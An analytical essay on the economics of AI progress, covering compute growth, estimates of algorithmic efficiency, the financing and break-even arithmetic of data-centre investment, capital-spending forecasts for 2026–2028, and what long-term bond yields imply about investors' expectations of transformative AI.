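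The leading laboratories can increase their computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, so OpenAI had roughly a ninth of it. If OpenAI kept growing fourfold a year while the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it would need every AI chip in the world within about five years.

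### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If it triples, 100 chips can do a training run that used to take 300. Researchers usually estimate it the way economists estimate total factor productivity. They measure how much models have improved, subtract the part that additional compute can explain, and credit the rest to better methods.

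In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) combined compute and efficiency into a single measure, effective compute. If a developer has four times as much compute and uses it three times as efficiently, its effective compute is 12 times as large. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a famous image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

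*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 language models released since 2012. It estimated that efficiency roughly tripled every year, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold by 2023. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the study's first author, gave a newer estimate of tenfold a year, covering every stage of training. He warned that such figures could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure.

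| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from individual methods | 2.1× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All training, measured by time horizon | 3.5× |
| Epoch AI | All training, 2026 estimate | 10× |
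| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16–60× |

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's estimate tracks the models that reached a given score with the least training compute so far. A developer that follows others can copy known methods and learn from a stronger model's answers, so catching up may be much cheaper than getting there first. *GATE* (2025), the documentation for Epoch AI's model of automation, makes the same distinction and notes that effective compute does not capture it. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5 runs from about 2 to 37.

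### Methods that work best at scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the methods behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformer language models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the move to transformers, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with published estimates for untested methods included, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

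Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the amount of compute. These compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that was common in language research before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the amount of compute typical for a notable model in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 352 times.

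Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, multiplies the gain by another 3.7 at that budget. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. Because these gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of the total. Both help developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

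This makes it hard to tell better methods from higher spending. Suppose a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text, and then invents nothing more but trains the same design with more compute each year. Its methods appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what Ho and colleagues counted as better methods may therefore have resulted from larger budgets.

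The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable internal settings), so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also differ from Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5, a gap that better data or many small improvements might explain. Although the transformer needed large budgets to show its full value, those budgets would have achieved far less with LSTMs.

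Better data makes it even harder to separate the effect of spending from that of better methods. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, described an experiment that separated improvements in training data from improvements in model design. In 2019 an open dataset might contain only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could start from the whole internet and train a second model to pick out the most useful pages. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author write that a naive reading of their results would credit better data with most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually count data improvements as better methods, even though companies pay for some of the data. There are hardly any public estimates of how much they spend on it.

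### Paying for experiments

Discovering better methods also takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute for the final training of its products, and the other 90 percent for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. When a method found through these experiments halves the compute needed for the final run, the saving counts as algorithmic efficiency, even though the company paid for the experiments.

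The most valuable methods may be the most expensive to find. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and test. That would fit Gundlach and colleagues' results, since an idea that helps only in large models can look useless in a small experiment.

Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research effort, which combines staff and compute, has roughly tripled each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year. By these figures, a 1 percent increase in effort has gone with about a 1 percent increase in efficiency. If effort stopped growing, diminishing returns would probably slow further gains in efficiency.

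Better methods, as well as spending, seem to have driven recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, even though growth in chip sales had slowed after 2023. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for initial training. But reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, so developers and their customers have to keep paying for the gain.

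### If spending stopped rising

Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows twelvefold. If its compute budget then stopped rising, the same money would still buy more compute every year because chips improve. At Epoch AI's rate, compute would grow 1.49-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency might keep tripling, or its growth might slow in proportion to the growth of compute.

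| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months |
| Flat spending, methods improve as before | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 months |
| Flat spending, methods slow in proportion | 1.49× | 1.37× | 2× | 39 months |

With a flat budget, growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale falls by 40 percent if methods improve as before and by 71 percent if they slow in proportion. On these figures, rising spending has bought 40 to 71 percent of the progress. The flat budget could still be billions of dollars a year, and the example assumes that chipmakers would keep improving their products after their customers stopped spending more.

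Whitfill and colleagues model algorithmic progress with the equation that Charles Jones developed for research in general, using compute for experiments as the only input. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons then grow at rates proportional to the growth rate of that compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. If researchers also contribute and their number keeps growing, the growth rate of time horizons would fall by about 45 percent instead.

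OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In one analysis based on those projections, models that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that succeed 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delays would be longer if additional compute also brings smaller and smaller gains.

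The weakest part of the argument is the link between compute and better methods. Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the record equally well. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods were nearly constant, and found that models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, as expected. This supports the claim that larger training runs lengthen time horizons, but it does not show that finding better methods requires ever more experiments. The argument also assumes that AI researchers could not make up for a shortage of compute.

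Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as a developer has enough compute to use them. With fixed compute, capabilities would eventually stop improving however good the methods became. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If compute became scarce, laboratories would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do. This change in research, which applies John Hicks's theory of induced innovation to computing, could make the slowdown smaller than past data suggest.

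## Can the AI boom keep paying for itself?

Much of AI's progress has come from rising spending, so further progress depends partly on someone continuing to pay. In Kurzweil's economic loop, this money comes from customers. Customers now cover most of the cost of running AI models, but much of the money for new data centres comes from older businesses, lenders and shareholders who expect AI to earn more later.

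### Who pays whom

Most of the spending passes through a few cloud companies, which build data centres and rent out computing power. The largest, known in the industry as hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, goes to builders, power suppliers and above all chipmakers. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects worldwide chip sales of $1.6 trillion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure and nearly four times that of 2019.

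AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of this computing power. They pay for it with revenue from customers and money from investors, some of which are cloud companies. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends it all on renting that company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion in revenue although no outside customer has bought anything. Even when outside customers pay, adding the laboratories' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue counts some of the money twice.

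### What revenue covers

Alphabet is very profitable, but its operations did not bring in enough cash to cover its expansion in the third quarter of 2026. They brought in $42.3 billion, and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet more than covered the gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares.

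Cash from operations thus covered 82 percent of the spending, but most of it came from older businesses such as search advertising. Google Cloud, which sells computing power and AI services, doubled its revenue in a year to $30.7 billion and made an operating profit of $11.1 billion, as 정 (2026) reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*. That profit would have paid for only 22 percent of the new equipment. This figure slightly understates how far AI pays for itself, because some of the equipment also serves search and YouTube. The quarter was also unusually weak for cash, partly because Alphabet was building up inventory. Over the first nine months of 2026, cash from operations covered 96 percent of capital expenditure.

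Alphabet still reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the quarter, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. The portion recorded each quarter is called depreciation, and Alphabet's was only $8.4 billion. If Alphabet kept buying equipment at the same rate for long enough, depreciation would rise to about $51 billion a quarter. Unless its other earnings grew, its operating profit of $40.6 billion would become a loss of about $2.4 billion. The equipment has to bring in a lot of new revenue just to keep profits where they are.

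Other hyperscalers are in a similar position. The credit-rating agency S&P Global expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and does not expect a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*).

Anthropic's accounts look stronger because it rents most of its computers rather than building its own. Its filing for a stock-market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its free cash flow was about $3.4 billion. Anthropic also reported a loss of $80 billion, but nearly all of that was a change in the paper value of notes that convert into shares.

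Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasises the slowdown. Revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, but only 47 percent from the second to the third. If sustained for a year, the slower rate would still more than quadruple revenue.

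Anthropic's customers have roughly covered its current costs, including research, but not its planned spending. By the third quarter it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. It had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Tully notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts listed in the original filing. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending beyond 2031, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

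Commitments like these spread the risk beyond the laboratories. Cloud companies build data centres because laboratories have promised to rent the computers, and lenders often finance the construction for the same reason. If a laboratory's revenue fell short, the laboratory, the cloud company and the lender could all lose money.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The market-research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, 106 percent more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. A year earlier, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast little more than half as much for 2026, though it left out ByteDance.

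The table compares TrendForce's forecast with others. Goldman Sachs's figures come from EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) and 东方财富网's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元* (2026). The last three rows come from 文's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026).

| Forecast | What it covers | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | All capital expenditure by nine cloud companies | $957bn | $1.53tn | none given |
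| Goldman Sachs, November | AI investment worldwide | $1.1tn | $1.8tn | none given |
| Goldman Sachs, December | AI infrastructure worldwide | $861bn | $1.34tn | $2.01tn |
| JPMorgan, November | AI-related capital expenditure | just over half the 2027 figure | $1.4tn | little or no quarterly growth by early 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | Capital expenditure by cloud companies | none given | none given | 12% growth |
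| Capital Economics | AI investment | none given | none given | about a 10% fall |

During 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for hyperscaler spending in 2027 from $950 billion to more than $1.1 trillion within a few months, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. Goldman based one of its estimates on the assumption that AI investment would reach 2 to 3 percent of GDP, as investment in railways and cars had. This historical analogy provides little evidence about whether customers will pay.

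The forecasters disagree most about 2028. Goldman thinks markets may be expecting the peak too early. It forecasts that companies will install 35 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2027 and 57 gigawatts in 2028. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) But it regards only about 35 gigawatts of the 2028 total as relatively low-risk, and the rest depends on projects that have not broken ground. If companies built only the low-risk part, installations in 2028 would be about the same as in 2027, which is close to what JPMorgan expects.

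Flat spending would still add a great deal of computing power, but the growth rate would fall. Suppose the world has 200 units of computing power and adds 100 a year. The total grows by 50 percent in the first year, 33 percent in the second and 25 percent in the third. Cheaper chips would offset part of this decline.

Higher memory prices also account for some of the recent growth in spending. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will make up 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. If those shares are applied to TrendForce's later totals, spending on memory would rise from about $450 billion to $1.04 trillion, while spending on everything else would fall slightly. The 68 percent is probably too high. Gartner expects total memory sales of only a little over $1 trillion in 2027, so the cloud companies would have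 to buy almost all the memory sold that year. But even if the share is much lower, a good part of the extra money would go to higher prices for the same chips.

### A break-even calculation

A data centre breaks even if its income repays the outlay, plus a return for whoever supplied the money, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. If the outlay is I, the equipment lasts n years and investors want a return of r a year, the income needed each year is

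I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

which is the formula for repaying a mortgage in equal instalments. Goldman expects the five largest US hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027. The table shows how much they would need to earn each year to recover that one year's spending, after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Return investors want | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
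|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $441bn | $277bn | $207bn |
| 10% | $483bn | $317bn | $246bn |
| 15% | $526bn | $358bn | $288bn |

The income needed depends more on how long the equipment stays useful than on the rate of return. If rapid progress makes chips obsolete after three years instead of five, the income needed at a 10 percent return rises by half. Buildings last longer than chips, so if a fifth of the money were spent on buildings that lasted 20 years, the middle figure would fall from $317 billion to $281 billion.

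Goldman itself estimates that the companies need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue over the next few years to break even, as 东方财富网 reported in *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). That is close to the middle of the table, so it may cover only one year's spending and leave out running costs. If running costs took a third of revenue, the companies would need $475 billion of revenue to earn $317 billion of income.

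Companies also keep buying equipment each year. If they spent $1.2 trillion a year on equipment that lasted five years, they would be paying for five years' purchases at once. They would then need nearly $1.6 trillion of income a year, or about $2.4 trillion of revenue. That revenue is about 4 percent of the $60 trillion that Mechanize estimated the world pays in wages. It is possible to reach if AI can do a large share of people's work, but very hard if AI remains a tool that makes them slightly faster.

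### Revenue has beaten the forecasts

The optimists have a good record so far. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people whose past predictions were unusually accurate, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better than superforecasters but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

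This is strong evidence that people are willing to pay for AI. Going from $100 billion to the $475 billion in the example would take about a year at Anthropic's latest growth rate. The comparison is rough because laboratories have costs besides renting computers, and cloud companies have other AI customers. Reaching $2.4 trillion would require a 24-fold increase from $100 billion.

But spending has also beaten forecasts, and it beat TrendForce's by an even larger margin. A company that sells and spends twice as much as expected is no closer to covering its spending. Todd's tally shows that demand was stronger than most people thought, which would help the companies break even if they slowed their spending, but it doesn't show that revenue will catch up if spending keeps accelerating.

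### What customers have measured

In the long run, customers will pay only what AI is worth to them, and few can yet say how much that is. 龙's article describes a June 2026 Goldman report on what companies told investors about the first quarter. About 54 percent mentioned AI in connection with productivity, 11 percent quantified a productivity gain in a specific use, and 2 percent quantified AI's effect on earnings. A quarter earlier, the last two shares were 10 percent and 1 percent.

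In the same report, workers estimated that AI had raised their total productivity by 2.2 percent, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier. A gain of that size could be worth about $400 billion a year, based on Mechanize's estimate of $18 trillion in annual US wages. But workers may misjudge their productivity, and employers would have no reason to buy AI if suppliers charged them the full value of the gain.

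Businesses have been buying more AI without waiting for proof that it pays off. The number of businesses paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 at the time of its filing. Some of this spending may be experimentation that companies will later cut back. Uber used up its annual AI budget in one quarter, which suggests that its staff found uses for AI and that the company had not planned to spend so much on it.

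OpenAI and Anthropic have also been cutting prices. If the price of a task halves, a laboratory has to sell more than twice as many tasks to increase its revenue. For decades, chip buyers increased their purchases by more than enough to make up for falling prices. AI companies need their customers to do the same, but much faster, because their costs are growing faster than chipmakers' ever did.

### When lenders become cautious

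Borrowing lets companies build before revenue arrives, but makes them dependent on lenders' confidence. In August 2026, JPMorgan expected technology, media and telecoms companies to issue $540 billion of bonds that year, including $317 billion from hyperscalers (金融界, *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元*, 2026). Investors had begun to tire of so much new debt. Recent bonds from SpaceX and Amazon traded poorly, and after S&P cut Oracle's credit rating, Oracle's bonds were priced almost like junk bonds, which carry a high risk of default.

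This caution has cost the stronger companies very little. At one point the extra interest lenders demanded from some hyperscalers rose by about 0.15 percentage points. On $317 billion of bonds, that is about $475 million a year, less than Alphabet spends on equipment in a day. JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of highly rated bonds, according to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026).

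JPMorgan sounded more cautious in November. According to 文, it expects the industry to spend $7 trillion on 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031, and thinks the bond market is close to the limit of what it can absorb. The bank estimates that $2.9 trillion will have to come from equity over five years, mostly from the companies' own cash flow. Profits from advertising, shopping and office software would then again be a main source of money for AI.

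Shareholders have become less patient too. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent the day after it reported negative free cash flow, their worst day ever, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). A lower share price makes selling new shares more expensive and may lead managers to cut their plans, even though it does not take cash from the company. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, though 文 does not report why.

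Fast technological progress can make lending riskier. JPMorgan expects loans secured on AI chips to become an important source of finance. If a much better chip comes out, the old ones lose value, and a lender who repossesses them may recover little of the loan.

### Power and parts

Some data centres may not get built even if the money is there. Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expects data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI would account for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency says grid connection delays are limiting growth, as are shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland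 far exceed what local grids can support.

The agency's forecast is hard to reconcile with the most ambitious spending plans. TrendForce (2026) expects the world's data centres to have about 155 gigawatts of power capacity in 2026, up 29 percent from 2025. In 2025 they used about 485 terawatt-hours, so they ran on average at a little under half of their capacity. Goldman's forecasts for 2026 to 2028 add up to 112 gigawatts of new AI data centres. If these ran at the same average rate, by 2028 they would use about 450 terawatt-hours a year, almost nine-tenths of the increase that the agency expects by 2030. Either the agency's figure is too low, or some of those data centres will open late or sit unused until they get power.

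Shortages could end the boom or make it last longer. A company that has paid for chips but cannot plug them in earns nothing from them while they age. But shortages also limit how much rivals can build, which keeps rents high for everyone whose data centres are running. Companies building fibre-optic networks in the 1990s had no such limit on their rivals.

### A small effect on GDP

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent. This seems low for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. The main reason is imports, since GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If $70 million of the spending on a $100 million data centre goes on imported equipment, the project adds $30 million to US GDP. Furman puts the total effect at about 0.6 percent when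 he includes the stock-market boom, which has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend.

Economists at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley expect US growth to slow from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027 as growth in AI investment slows from its peak, according to 金融界's *摩根大通等机构预计2027年美国GDP增速放缓至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资增速预计趋缓* (2026). None of them forecasts a collapse. Bank of America warns that investment could push up wages and prices if it keeps growing by more than 10 percent a year, and that a sudden fall in investment would hurt share prices, consumer spending and jobs.

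Capital Economics calculates that a 10 percent fall in AI investment in 2028 might take only 0.1 percentage points off US growth. Imports would also fall, offsetting much of the loss, and the Asian economies that make the equipment would suffer more. A simultaneous stock-market crash would do more damage, because American consumers have been spending some of their stock-market gains.

Construction adds to GDP only while companies are building. For the economic loop to work across the whole economy, the finished data centres have to make other businesses more productive, so that higher incomes can pay for the next round. Furman calls the signs of this so far "debatable and not large".

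## Do financial markets expect a singularity?

National accounts record the past, but investors trade on what they expect over the next several decades. Anyone who buys a 30-year government bond in 2026 has to guess what the economy will be like in the 2050s. If most investors thought a singularity was near, interest rates should reflect that belief.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

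Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, interest rates would rise until enough people were willing to lend. In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that expecting human extinction would have the same effect, because nobody would be around to spend the savings.

Economists' standard saving rule puts numbers on this. It assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. In the simplest case, doubling what people spend halves the value to them of one more dollar. If their spending grows by 20 percent over the next year, a dollar will then be worth only 1/1.2 as much to them as a dollar today. Lenders would need $1.20 back for every dollar just to come out even, and slightly more to make up for the wait. The general rule is

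r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is impatience, and g is the expected growth rate of spending per person. The constant θ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It equals 1 in the simplest case. The table assumes that impatience is 1 percent a year.

| θ | Real interest rate with 2% growth | Real interest rate with 20% growth |
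|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% |
| 1 | 3% | 21% |
| 2 | 5% | 41% |

A risk of extinction works like impatience, so a risk of 1 percent a year adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

Rates on long-term bonds should rise well before growth does. Suppose θ is 1 and everyone expects ten years of 2 percent growth followed by twenty years of 20 percent growth. A 10-year bond would yield 3 percent, but a 30-year bond would yield about 15 percent, the average short-term rate expected over its life.

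### What long-term real rates show

The US government sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. The 10-year TIPS yield was 2.95 percent in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent at the end of March. Basil Halperin, interviewed that day, called this the highest rate in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms (Mercatus Center, 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*). Both yields are typical of an economy that people expect to grow by about 2 percent a year.

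This reading depends on interest rates following growth expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* by comparing professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years with yields on inflation-linked bonds and, in a larger group of countries, with ordinary bond yields minus expected inflation. When forecasters raised their growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. That suggests a θ of about 0.5, so 20 percent growth would still mean real rates of around 11 percent.

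Growth forecasts and real interest rates are related, but only weakly. Changes in the forecasts never explained more than 10 percent of the changes in real rates, and no forecaster in the data expected anything like 20 percent growth. The evidence on how extinction risk would affect rates is even more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

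The ordinary 30-year Treasury yield rose from 4.63 percent in February 2026 to 5.66 percent in October, then eased to 5.30 percent in late November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real rates, not expected inflation. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that, according to three models, much of the year's increase came from investors expecting higher short-term rates.

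Even if faster expected growth caused the whole one-point rise between February and October, a θ of 0.5 would imply expected growth only two points higher. That would be a remarkable boom, but far short of a singularity. Other causes are also likely, and Halperin mentions monetary policy and technology companies' borrowing for data centres, which competes with other borrowing for the same savings.

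Matthew Klein noted in his newsletter The Overshoot in 2026 that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, from a higher starting point than today's. The yield on 10-year TIPS passed 4 percent in early 2000. By this measure, investors expected faster growth during the dot-com boom than they do now.

But low yields do not rule out a small chance of a singularity. In the example above, the 30-year yield is 3 percent if growth stays slow and 15 percent if it takes off after ten years. If investors gave the fast path a 10 percent chance, the yield would rise only to about 3.3 percent, and even a 50 percent chance would raise it only to 5.2 percent. A dollar in 2056 will be worth far more if growth has been slow, so the slow path largely determines what investors will pay for the bond today. Current yields are hard to reconcile with investors thinking that 20 percent growth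 is likely in the next few decades, but they could easily reflect a one-in-ten chance.

### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how bond yields move around AI news. Its July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the saving rule, yields should have risen if the releases made investors expect faster growth.

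Around AI model releases, Treasury yields fell on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began two to three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. They also used Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, to separate encouraging releases from disappointing ones. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table shows how often chance would produce a change in yields as large as the observed one, after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

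| Releases | Within 15 trading days | Within 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% |
| The 17 that brought forecasts forward | 0.7% | 4% |
| The 13 that pushed forecasts back | 98% | 74% |

Yields therefore fell when AI seemed to be progressing faster than expected, and did not clearly change when progress seemed slower. On average, even the disappointing releases slightly raised forecasters' confidence that AI would reach human level before 2040, which may explain the difference.

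The sample is small, and many of the releases are close together. Sixteen came in 2025, so with the longer window, the average trading day that year fell within about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a statistical method to separate the overlapping effects, but it works fully only if every release in a group has the same effect. Leaving out any one date made little difference, but the result became statistically insignificant without certain pairs or trios of dates. In the result's favour, an earlier version of the study used only 15 dates, according to MIT Sloan, and in the update, yields still fell around the encouraging releases when 2025 was analysed alone.

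Taken literally, the saving rule with a θ of 2 implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That explanation is strange, because investors would have had to become steadily more pessimistic about growth as AI improved.

Investors might instead have become less afraid of extinction, or less hopeful of unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi tested this by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with TIPS that pay out on the same date. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make both worthless, so a change in the chance of either should not affect the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

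Other factors outweighed any effect of the releases. The 10-year real yield has risen by more than a percentage point from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022.

### Who expects to gain?

Falling yields make more sense if bond buyers expect the gains from AI to go to other people. If a worker's income next year will either double or halve, with equal odds, it will rise by 25 percent on average. But an extra dollar will be worth half as much to the worker if income doubles and twice as much if it halves, so on average it will be worth 25 percent more than a dollar today. Impatience aside, the worker would be willing to save even at an interest rate of minus 20 percent.

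Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI's benefits are unequal in this way. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Ricardo Caballero makes a related argument that AI lowers interest rates by making the wealthy richer, because they save more of their money than other people do.

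A follow-up study may support the idea that distribution matters. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Open models might spread the gains more widely, but they also come from different companies than the closed ones, and there are fewer of them.

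*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Lustig, Kung and Paron, suggests that AI makes US government debt safer, since faster growth would bring in more tax revenue. Investors would then accept a lower yield even if they expected faster growth. But the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

Unequal gains could also push interest rates up. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumed that people's wealth when AI takes over most work would determine how much AI labour they controlled. People would then compete to build up wealth beforehand, and one-year rates could reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without that competition. The same economist reached opposite conclusions by changing the assumption about how people share in the gains.

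The saving rule also assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". Philip Trammell has shown that new products could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. If AI produced a treatment that added decades to life, people might save for it even if they expected to be rich. In that case, real rates could stay low until a singularity.

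### Should share prices have tripled?

In a 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil argued that share prices were too low because investors wrongly expected growth to stay constant. According to his models, prices would triple if everyone understood that growth was accelerating, which would add $40 trillion to a stock market worth $20 trillion. He thought investors would gradually recognize the acceleration over the next several years.

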